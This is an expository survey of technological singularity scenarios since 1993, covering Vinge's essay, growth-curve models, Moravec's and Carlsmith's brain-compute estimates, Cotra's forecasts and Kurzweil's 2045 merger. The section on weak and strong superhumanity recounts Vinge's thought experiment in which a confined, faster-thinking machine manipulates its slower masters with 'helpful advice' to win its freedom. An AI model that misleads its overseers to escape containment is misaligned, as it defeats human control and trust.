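# Singularity scenarios since 1993: the main versions compared

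## Vinge's 1993 essay and the ideas the scenarios share

The technological singularity is a hypothetical turning point at which technology produces minds that out-think the best humans, and after which people's models of the future stop working. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction writer, gave the standard statement of the idea in a talk at a symposium in Westlake, Ohio, in March 1993. NASA's proceedings of the symposium, *Vision-21* (1993), include both his talk and one by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Vinge relied on Moravec's charts of computing power.

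Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, wrote that he believed technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been saying "thirty years" for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in March 2023 without it. As of December 2026, about four years remain in the wider range. Vinge stood by that range in comments he wrote in 2003, which appear in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013).

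Vinge had predecessors. Ulam (1958), in his memoir of the mathematician, *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about ever faster technical change that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", though von Neumann apparently meant ordinary progress, not superhuman intelligence. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

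### Four routes

Vinge described four ways superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect. He called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, because they raise human ability with tools instead of building a separate mind. He thought this was very likely easier than pure AI, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans, and he sketched research projects for it.

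The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. (In 2003 he added that the biological route also depends on hardware, indirectly.) He reasoned that it is probably foolish to expect human-equivalent machines until computers have the raw power of a brain. At a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that this parity was ten to forty years away, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own range is almost the same, which is somewhat odd because it leaves little room for the delay he expected between hardware parity and self-aware machines. He thought the software would need many false starts, so that such machines would arrive only once hardware was well beyond the power of the brain.

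### Why a runaway, and why an unpredictable one

Vinge argued that progress will be much faster once something smarter than people drives it, and he saw no reason why that progress should not include creating still smarter entities on a still shorter timescale. He drew an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt and even invent, but often no faster than natural selection works, because every trial has to happen in the real world. Humans can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. Machines that ran such simulations at far higher speed would open a gap between themselves and humans like the one between humans and other animals. Vinge did not think governments could stop this, because every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a ban merely ensures that someone else gets there first.

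The analogy shows that a faster way of trying things out has changed the pace of events once before, but not that the process reinforces itself. For that, each gain in intelligence must more than make up for the added difficulty of the next design problem, and "no reason why not" is a weak argument that it will. Most of the later scenarios are attempts to make a stronger argument from hardware trends, economic models or measurements of research productivity.

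The singularity was described as unpredictable from the start. In a 1983 magazine piece quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge compared the transition to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole, and complained that it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible to write. The reason he gave later was that humans would no longer supply the creative impetus. Technology forecasts assume things about what people will want and manage to invent, so they would have no basis once people no longer drove invention.

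In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's essay, and the most frequent complaint was about the word "unknowable". Hanson himself objected that a creature with human-level understanding can grasp higher levels at least in a general way, if slowly, and that the word had become a mental block that kept clever people from thinking past a certain point. Vinge replied that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he was prepared to defend a mild one, that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively less understandable than progress in the past. He also described a superhuman that people could imagine fairly well, a mind whose conscious part is no deeper than ours but whose intuition is extraordinarily good. The mild claim is much easier to believe, and it is compatible with the detailed forecasts that other writers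 later made.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

The essay's most useful distinction comes from its discussion of whether people could keep a superhuman machine safely locked up. Vinge asked readers to imagine being confined to a house, with limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Half a minute for the masters would be about a year for the prisoner, who over some years of that faster time would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge called a mind that thinks as a human does, only faster, weakly superhuman.

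Strong superhumanity differs from human intelligence in kind. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and consider whether a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. At a million times normal speed, those years would pass in under nine hours, but the mind would presumably still be a dog's. He added that rewiring the mind before speeding it up might produce something different.

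Vinge could only guess what a strongly superhuman mind would be like. He thought such minds would probably exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem. He also thought that most speculation about superintelligence assumed the weak kind, but that the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about the strong kind. The case for unpredictability also relies on the strong kind, because a city of very fast humans would be hard to keep up with but would still have recognisable motives and institutions.

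### Growth curves

Vinge described growth faster than exponential, although he called it "an exponential runaway". Exponential growth doubles at regular intervals, whereas the intervals between his successive generations of minds keep shrinking. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* notes that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model, and that shrinking doubling times can lead to infinity or only to acceleration, depending on the exact form of the equation.

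Let x stand for whatever is growing (computing power, knowledge, economic output) and dx/dt for how fast it is growing at a given moment. In the simplest feedback, the speed is proportional to the amount already there: dx/dt = x. Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = e^t, which is exponential growth. It doubles every 0.69 units of time, like money earning compound interest at a fixed rate. It eventually passes every finite level but never becomes infinite.

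Now make the feedback slightly stronger, so that doubling x more than doubles its speed: dx/dt = x^a, with a above 1. Rearranging and integrating from x = 1 gives

1/x^(a−1) = 1 − (a−1)t.

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at t = 1/(a−1), which is t = 10 when a = 1.1. The left-hand side can be zero only if x is infinite. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, worked out the same family of curves; for a = 1.1 his solution is x = (10/(10−t))^10. The first doubling takes 0.67 units of time and each later one takes about 93% as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten units. This kind of growth is called hyperbolic, and the date at which it reaches infinity is a finite-time singularity. Every a above 1 produces such a date, and the closer a is to 1, the later it comes. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025)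 gives the general formula: if dx/dt = k·x^a, the date is x(0)^(1−a) / (k(a−1)), so a higher starting level or a larger k makes it earlier.

In double-exponential growth, the exponent itself grows exponentially. Moravec got this curve from dx/dt = x(1 + log x), whose solution is x = e^(e^t − 1). Logistic, or S-shaped, growth comes from dx/dt = x(1 − x/K). It starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling K. The table shows all four curves starting from x = 1, with K = 1,000 for the logistic curve.

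| Time t | Exponential | Hyperbolic, a = 1.1 | Double exponential | S-shaped, K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 5.6 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 148 | 1,024 | about 10^64 | 129 |
| 9 | 8,103 | 10 billion | about 5 × 10^3518 | 890 |
| 10 | 22,026 | infinite | about 3 × 10^9565 | 957 |

At t = 1 three of the four curves are nearly indistinguishable, so early data rarely settle which one the world is following. The double exponential never becomes infinite, yet it is far above the hyperbolic curve for almost the whole period. Knowing that a curve has a singularity is therefore little help in judging which curve is higher at dates of practical interest. A small change to an equation can also create a singularity. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm in his double-exponential equation makes the curve reach infinity at about t = 1.57.

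In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) gives a general test for whether growth leads to a singularity. It does if the times taken by each small gain, from the starting level to infinity, add up to a finite total. The usual models of self-improving AI consider only growth rates that are powers of the current level, x. In these models, all growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord argues that this has led modellers to conflate two very different kinds of explosive growth, one that reaches infinity in finite time and one that is faster than exponential but does not.

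Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity, and using these models doesn't require that belief. In the models, the time it takes for one AI system to help build the next must shrink towards zero. At some point it will stop shrinking, and the equation will no longer describe the world. Physicists treat the infinities in theories of gravity in much the same way, as signs of where the theory ceases to apply. The equation can still be a good one up to that point, and because a hyperbolic curve climbs so steeply near its end, a fit that holds for a short time may hold over an enormous range of ability. The date of the infinity is the latest by which some force missing from the equation must have taken over, perhaps a ceiling that turns the whole curve into an S.

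In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) explained that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, for a place where some regularity is lost, and from physics, for a place where the rules change profoundly. He did not mean infinity, and in his 1998 replies he called that suggestion probably the word's greatest weakness.

### Takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level ability to far superhuman ability. Vinge distinguished hard from soft takeoffs, which other writers call fast and slow. In 2003 he said a hard takeoff would last a few hundred hours and a soft one decades, perhaps more than a century. By 2005 he put the hard version at under 100 hours, with no obvious warning signs, and the soft version at years. A takeoff of six months fits none of these definitions, so a prediction of a "fast" takeoff is unclear unless it gives a duration. Vinge expected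 a very fast transition but hoped for a slow one, which would leave time to plan and experiment. He most feared an arms race between two states, with the equivalent of decades of espionage taking place in its last few hours.

Sandberg separates the speed of a takeoff from whether it is local or global. In a local takeoff, one project or a small group pulls far ahead of everyone else. In a global one, the whole economy speeds up together as firms and countries buy, copy and build on one another's advances. The two distinctions are logically independent, since a world economy could double every month without any one firm controlling it. In practice they are probably linked, because a shorter takeoff gives rivals less time to catch up.

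### The scenarios

Moravec asked when computers would match the raw power of the brain, and expected intelligent robots to follow. The inventor Ray Kurzweil projected the exponential growth of computing forward and predicted a merger of people and machines in 2045. Hanson worked out the economics of uploads, which are computer models of particular human brains that behave as the originals would. Other researchers fitted curves to the history of world population and output and used them to predict a date. Eliezer Yudkowsky, David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom developed Good's loop, in which AI improves itself, and Yudkowsky and Hanson argued over whether one project or the whole economy would take off. In a more recent version, AI automates AI research, and the outcome depends on software, chips and factories. Other scenarios involve human intelligence, which genetic enhancement would raise and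 which human-computer teams, brain implants and networks would amplify. In the last group of scenarios, progress levels off before any of this happens.

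## Moravec: computers as powerful as the brain

Vinge took his hardware dates from Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, who thought AI had disappointed because its computers were far too weak. Moravec (1998) argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI performance improves at the same pace as researchers get access to faster hardware. If that is right, a forecast needs only estimates of the brain's computing power and of when that much power will become cheap.

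Moravec measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. In thirty years of work on computer vision, 1 MIPS had been enough to follow a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complex grey patch (as smart bombs do), and 100 MIPS to follow a road.

### From the retina to the brain

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, and neuroscientists understand it unusually well. About a million nerve fibres leave it, each signalling changes of light in one small patch of the image. Moravec counted this as a million detections of edges or motion, repeated about ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one comparable detection, so the retina's work comes to

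100 instructions × 1,000,000 detections × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second,

or 1,000 MIPS. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Scaling up by volume gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

Supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of this, but Moravec thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to make one artificial human when there were already plenty of real ones. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and roughly every 12 months by the late 1990s. If that trend continued, home computers would reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

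The estimate allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions per second, which is probably too few to simulate a real one. Moravec had in mind efficient programs that reproduce what groups of a thousand neurons do together. An upload would probably need much more computing power. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

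Moravec had already revised his estimate of the brain's computing power twice, as he recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he compared switching in brains and in circuits and got 10^12 operations per second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10^13. He later scaled by volume instead, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 10^14. This last change raised the computing power required tenfold, but his date for a cheap machine stayed near 2030 because computing prices had begun to fall faster. His dates from the 1970s were much earlier. He thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could provide the hardware in about ten years, and his paper *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* likewise concluded that the gap, then a factor of a million, could close in a decade.

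### The long stall and Deep Blue

Computers improved enormously between 1960 and 1990 but AI did not, which is an obvious objection to Moravec's argument. He replied that the power available to a single AI program had stayed near 1 MIPS while general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) attributes this to AI laboratories' budgets per machine, which fell about as fast as the price of computing, from $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. After 1990 the power available to AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and programs began to recognise speech and drive vehicles across the country.

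Chess was an exception to the stall, because computer companies lent their best machines for the publicity. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary chess program uses about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's specialised chips did work equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, or 1/30 of Moravec's estimate for the human brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, and took the match as support for the estimate.

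The match is weak support for the estimate of 100 million MIPS, because nobody had independently measured Kasparov's efficiency and a ratio of 1/300 would have sounded just as plausible. The match could have counted against the estimate only if a machine had needed far more than 100 million MIPS to win.

### Hanson's question

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (March 1998), Robin Hanson questioned Moravec's central claim by asking whose computer determines how fast AI advances. If it is the typical researcher's, a funder could speed up AI by firing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it is the most powerful one available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that nobody in the field had a fast computer before 1990.

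Moravec replied that some did have one, but it was little use to them. In 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, and never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. As for firing people, giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would have multiplied their computing power by a hundred, a lead of about seven years, but he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that by Moravec's own logic the favoured 1% would still be ahead.

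Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, and built a small model to show where. In it, a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, and computing costs halve annually. A thousand researchers with a workstation each get human-level AI in year 20, when their machines reach 100 million MIPS. If the funder fires half of them and spends the savings on computers, the hardware is ready in year 19. With 125 researchers it is ready in year 17, and with ten, each using a $10 million supercomputer, in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error in fourteen years, because many advances depend on luck, which takes many attempts.

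Hanson answered that the model still lacked a production function, a formula for how quickly a given number of researchers with given machines makes discoveries. If hiring everyone at once carried no penalty, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and employ millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. That plan is absurd, presumably because discoveries build on one another, so the strong version of Moravec's claim cannot be right. Moravec ended up defending only the claim that computing power was the main constraint under the conditions of the time.

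Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Progress in chess, vision and speech recognition tracked computing power, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because computing power seemed to limit them. They had instead chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knows. Moravec thought this was a giant mistake, because most human intelligence is unconscious and needs vast computing power as well as vast knowledge. That was a reasonable guess in 1998, but the examples in his paper could not establish it.

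### Other estimates of the brain

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used Moravec's figure as a lower bound. He calculated an upper bound of about 10^17 operations per second by counting every signal in the brain, assuming 10^11 neurons, 5,000 synapses (connections) per neuron, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. He expected the best supercomputers to reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024.

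Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, revisited the question for the foundation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than thirty experts. He too counted signals, but he thought neurons fire only 0.1 to 1 times a second. He allowed 1 to 100 arithmetic operations for each signal that crosses a synapse, which gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. He judged it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

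Carlsmith also faulted the retina argument because the retina does more than detect edges and motion. It can, for example, anticipate movement and signal when something expected is missing. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second, at least ten thousand times Moravec's figure, although they may use more computation than necessary. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds uncertainty, because the multiplier ranges from a thousand to a million depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use.

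| Estimate | Method | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | Switching in brains and circuits | 10^12 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^13 |
| Moravec, 1998 | Retina, scaled by volume | 10^14 |
| Sandberg, 1998 | Signals between columns of cells in the cortex | 10^16 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Every signal at every synapse | 10^17 |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | Signals at lower firing rates | 10^13 to 10^17 |

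The highest figure is 100,000 times the lowest, but this matters less if computing gets cheaper quickly. If prices halve every year, as Moravec assumed, the difference moves the date when computers match the brain by about 17 years, compared with more than 40 if prices halve every two and a half years.

### From running a brain to training one

These estimates concern the computing power needed to run a mind once somebody has written the software. In machine learning, developers obtain the software by training, which means running the system an enormous number of times and adjusting it. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, therefore asked instead, in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), when a developer could afford to train a model whose effect on the world would match that of the Industrial Revolution.

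Cotra used several biological comparisons, or "anchors", to estimate the total computation. A brain that performs 10^15 operations per second performs a total of 10^24 in its first 32 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Cotra thought human engineers would need about a thousand times more. Evolution gives the largest figure, about 10^41 operations in the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. She gave most weight to a third approach, which takes a neural network that needs somewhat more computation to run than a brain and uses observed trends to estimate how much data it would need. The estimate depends heavily on how long the model must act before its trainers can tell whether a change has improved it. The median is about 10^32 operations if seconds or minutes are enough, and about 10^37 if it takes weeks or years.

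Combining the anchors with forecasts of prices, spending and better algorithms gave a 10% chance of such a model by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, according to a summary by the research group Epoch AI. The 2052 date now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, found that Cotra had roughly foreseen the growth in spending and the fall in prices but had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She had assumed, based mainly on one study of image classifiers, that they would become about 30% more efficient each year, but they improved by about 200%. With smaller errors included, her forecast implied that effective computing power (hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years the difference compounds to a factor of more than 200. With corrected inputs,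 a later version of the model by Tom Davidson gives a date of about 2030.

The corrected date matches current expectations, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't validate the anchors. Cotra had judged how far human designs lag behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed an objection from a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, that most such comparisons would have given nearly the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so they contain little information about machine learning in 2020.

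### What happened at parity

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well, but only for peak arithmetic. IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer had passed 10^14 operations per second by October 2005. By 2020, as Carlsmith noted, a single V100 graphics chip costing about $10,000 could do up to 10^14. Cotra assumed that prices would halve every two and a half years, and the 2026 retrospective judged her price forecast close to right. On that assumption, the same computing power costs a little under $2,000 at the end of 2026 and will cost $1,000 in about 2028. Moravec expected memory to keep pace with speed, at one megabyte per MIPS, so his artificial brain also needs 100 terabytes, but a V100 has at most 32 gigabytes.

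Computers reached the power Moravec had specified without gaining the abilities he expected. In a postscript written when Blue Gene/L passed Moravec's figure, Bostrom saw no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, and in 2008 he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%. Moravec had also hoped for "universal robots" as competent as a lizard by about 2010, which would need only 5,000 MIPS. Computers that powerful were common by then, but the robots did not appear. The neural-network researcher Włodzisław Duch had warned in the 1998 commentary that intelligent machines need the right structure as well as speed.

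Training computation fits the record better. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10^23 operations to train, a tenth of Cotra's figure for what a human brain performs in its first 32 years. The computing power used to train leading models has since grown about 3.6-fold a year, which implies roughly 2 × 10^26 operations for a leading model in 2026, or about 200 times Cotra's figure. AI ability rose steeply over the same period. The evaluator METR measures it by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. This was about an hour in March 2025, and METR's report of November 2026 put public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

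Moravec was right that computing power had been holding AI back. Epoch AI notes that many methods behind the recent successes are decades old and became competitive only when researchers got more computing power. But by the 2026 retrospective's figures, better algorithms tripled effective computing power each year, accounting for nearly half of its doublings. Hardware alone would have produced much slower growth.

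### Hardware overhang

If software can lag behind hardware, the length of the lag affects what happens when software catches up. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined an argument they found in Moravec, Vinge and others that cheap hardware will exceed the brain within decades, that the software will probably follow within two more decades, and that human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060. The claim about software is the weak step. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) observed that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable gain in machine intelligence. He suspected that progress depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so that 10,000 people working for a year probably cannot match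 1,000 people working for ten.

If the software is easy to write, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford a computer that runs it. They will have little capacity left for extra copies, so the growth in hardware supply will at first limit the speed of the intelligence explosion. If the software comes late, hardware will already be well past the level of the brain, and the program's owners can run many copies, or much faster ones, as soon as it works. This surplus of computing power, called a hardware overhang, makes the transition abrupt. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. He also thought a late singularity would be more dangerous, because it would give societies little warning and reward those who skimped on safety.

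Machine learning weakens the first half of this argument, because training a model takes far more computation than running it. A training run of 2 × 10^26 operations, spread over a hundred days, needs about 2 × 10^19 per second. The same machines could then run some 20,000 minds at Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 each. A developer that trains a human-level model therefore has a considerable overhang from the start, however early the software arrives. The wider stock of chips is also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records that Broadcom alone shipped TPUs, Google's AI chips, equivalent to 2 million of Nvidia's H100s in the third quarter of 2026. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so by Carlsmith's figure those shipments could do the arithmetic of 2 million brains.

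The second half assumes that human-level software arrives more or less at once, after a long period in which little works. So far AI has improved in many steps, and companies have used the spare hardware at each one. The transition could still be abrupt if the lack of one ability, such as learning reliably from long experience, were holding back everything else and a new method suddenly supplied that ability.

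## Kurzweil: accelerating returns and the merger of 2045

In his forecast, Moravec took the falling price of computing as given. The inventor Ray Kurzweil tried to explain it, and thought his explanation applied to technology in general. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes two feedbacks. Engineers use the best tools they have to build better ones, so capability grows exponentially. And as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on it, so the exponential growth itself speeds up.

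Kurzweil thought progress with any one method, which he called a paradigm, follows an S-curve, eventually levelling off before another method takes over. In computing he counted five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over.

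Kurzweil's main evidence was a plot of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but this line curved upward. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001.

Kurzweil thought the overall rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives roughly that figure: 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. If the rate doubles smoothly, the total is about 14,800. A bigger problem is that progress has no agreed unit, so the law of accelerating returns can be tested only for particular technologies.

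The choice of technologies then matters a great deal. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he seems to have picked examples that fit and left out the many that do not. Airliners, for instance, are about as fast as they were in the 1960s. A defender can always say that such a technology has exhausted its paradigm and that a successor will come, but the law gives no reason why the successor should arrive on time. Computing had changed paradigms four times without a long pause, which is encouraging but limited evidence. In 1999 Kurzweil expected nanotube lattices to be a prevalent form of circuitry by 2019, but computers still run on silicon.

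### The equations

Kurzweil set out the mathematics in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, W the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and t time. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power:

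V = c1W

dW/dt = c2V

Substituting the first into the second gives dW/dt = c1c2W, whose solution is W = W0·e^(c1c2t). This is ordinary exponential growth.

To make it accelerate, he added the resources that people devote to computing, N, and assumed that they grow exponentially: N = c3·e^(c4t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to the power of each machine multiplied by the resources:

dW/dt = c2NV = c1c2c3·e^(c4t)·W

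Dividing by W and integrating from t = 0 gives

W = W0·exp[(c1c2c3/c4)(e^(c4t) − 1)].

This is a double exponential. The growth rate of knowledge at any moment is c1c2c3·e^(c4t), so whenever resources double, the doubling time of knowledge halves. (The formula in the 2001 essay was a slip. It simplifies to an exponential of t², which grows more slowly.)

Kurzweil based his dates on a double exponential curve fitted to twentieth-century computing machines. On this curve, $1,000 buys 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11) calculations per second. He put the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second, enough to reproduce what each brain region does, and thought simulating every neuron and connection in detail would take about 10^19.

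| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Doubling time on the curve | Kurzweil's milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4 years | |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 14 months | |
| 2023 | 10^16 | 11 months | One human brain for $1,000 |
| 2037 | 10^21 | 9 months | One human brain for one cent |
| 2049 | 10^26 | 8 months | Ten billion human brains for $1,000 |

The double exponential depends entirely on how N grows. Sandberg objected that Kurzweil never explained why resources should grow at their own steady rate instead of growing with knowledge. The objection is serious because, in Kurzweil's own account, people spend more on computing as it improves, which makes N depend on W. If N is proportional to W, the equation becomes dW/dt = kW², and knowledge reaches infinity at a definite date. The same happens if N grows only as W^0.1, which gives dW/dt = kW^1.1, the hyperbolic curve in the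 first section's table. Kurzweil's equations avoid a finite-time singularity only because they omit this feedback from knowledge to resources.

### The exchange with Moravec and Vinge

Kurzweil knew about the steeper curves. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) starts from the idea that inventions multiply one another's effects. If one discovery halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the work that a given set of circuits can do, together they give a fourfold gain. Equal additions to knowledge (W) therefore multiply computing power (V) by equal factors, so V = exp(W).

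When people do all the research at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1, and computing power grows as e^t, an ordinary Moore's law. When computers do all of it, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed:

dW/dt = V = exp(W)

Rearranging gives exp(−W)dW = dt. If t is zero at the singularity and negative before it, integrating gives exp(−W) = −t, so V = −1/t and computing power is infinite at t = 0. Moravec thought the most realistic version was dW/dt = 1 + V, in which people keep working while computers gradually overtake them. Its solution, V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), looks like Moore's law for a long time and then shoots up to infinity.

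Moravec thought V = exp(W) was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete and a growing stock of knowledge takes more and more computation to search. He found that weaker versions, such as V = exp(√W) and V = W², still produced a singularity, but that V = W, which is Kurzweil's assumption, did not.

In a discussion between Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge, which Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil replied that it is hard to justify assuming that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than one. He compared knowledge to a network. If the number of internet users doubles, the internet becomes more useful to each of them, but not twice as useful. He thought its value to each user grows as the logarithm of the number of users, n, so its total value grows as n log n. Applying this to knowledge gives dW/dt = W + W log W, the double-exponential equation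 from the first section.

In the appendix he added that infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy are apparently finite. But a hyperbolic curve need only hold until some limit intervenes, and finite resources would eventually stop his own double exponential too. In *Singularity is Near Epilogue* (2005) he put the capacity of the whole universe at about 10^90 calculations per second, which $1,000 would buy in about 2131 on his fitted curve. Finite resources are therefore no reason to prefer one curve to the other. His better argument was that the double exponential matched the data up to that time.

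Kurzweil's equations also have no separate term for human researchers. In Moravec's realistic version, the pattern of growth changes when computers overtake people, but in Kurzweil's it stays the same when AI reaches human level. This helps explain how Kurzweil could place human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity sixteen years later. The lack of any change at human level fits poorly with a passage in his 2001 essay, in which a thousand scientists, each thinking a thousand times faster than a human, do a millennium's work in a year and use some of it to make themselves even smarter.

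### Why 2045

The research group AI Impacts reconstructed the calculation behind the date in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). The calculation assumes that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. A year's spending would therefore buy 10^26 calculations per second, equal to the capacity of as many as ten billion human brains. Kurzweil did not think this was enough for a singularity, so he chose the mid-2040s, when he expected a year's spending to buy about a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

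AI Impacts described the date as largely a hardware extrapolation combined with a guess about how much machine computation would cause a large disruption. Lowering the guessed threshold from a billion to a million would move the singularity about seven years earlier on Kurzweil's curve.

Kurzweil also defines the singularity differently from Vinge. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he describes it as the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their computing power by millions. He expects AI to pass a demanding Turing test in 2029, in which judges question it by text and cannot tell it from a person. In the 2030s, he expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to artificial neurons in the cloud. The artificial part of a person's mind would soon have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part, and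 millions of times by 2045.

On this timetable, machines out-think people some years before 2045, so Vinge's singularity would come before Kurzweil's. Kurzweil's transition is slow and global in the first section's terms, since it takes sixteen years and spreads through the population as people adopt the technology. He thinks people will improve their own minds fast enough to keep up with it. In his account, the change is a rupture only to someone with today's brain, and growth rates stay finite throughout.

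The merger relies partly on nanobots, robots the size of a blood cell or smaller. In 2001 Kurzweil wanted them for a different purpose, to help engineers copy the brain's design into software. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries, scan every neuron and connection from close up, and send out the results by radio. He expected this by about 2030, because technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a one-millimetre device would shrink in thirty years to about six thousandths of a millimetre, slightly less than the width of a red blood cell.

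Developers have since obtained capable AI by training neural networks, without scanning anyone's brain in such detail, so nanobots are no longer needed for the software, but they are still part of the merger. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității* reports that Kurzweil told *The Guardian* they would enter the brain through the capillaries and help expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045. Falling computing prices are poor evidence for when this will be possible, because a robot in a capillary also needs power, steering, and materials that the body tolerates, and doctors would have to test it on people. Nobody has built one that can link a brain to a computer, and existing brain implants, which require surgery, work on a far smaller scale.

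### The milestone charts

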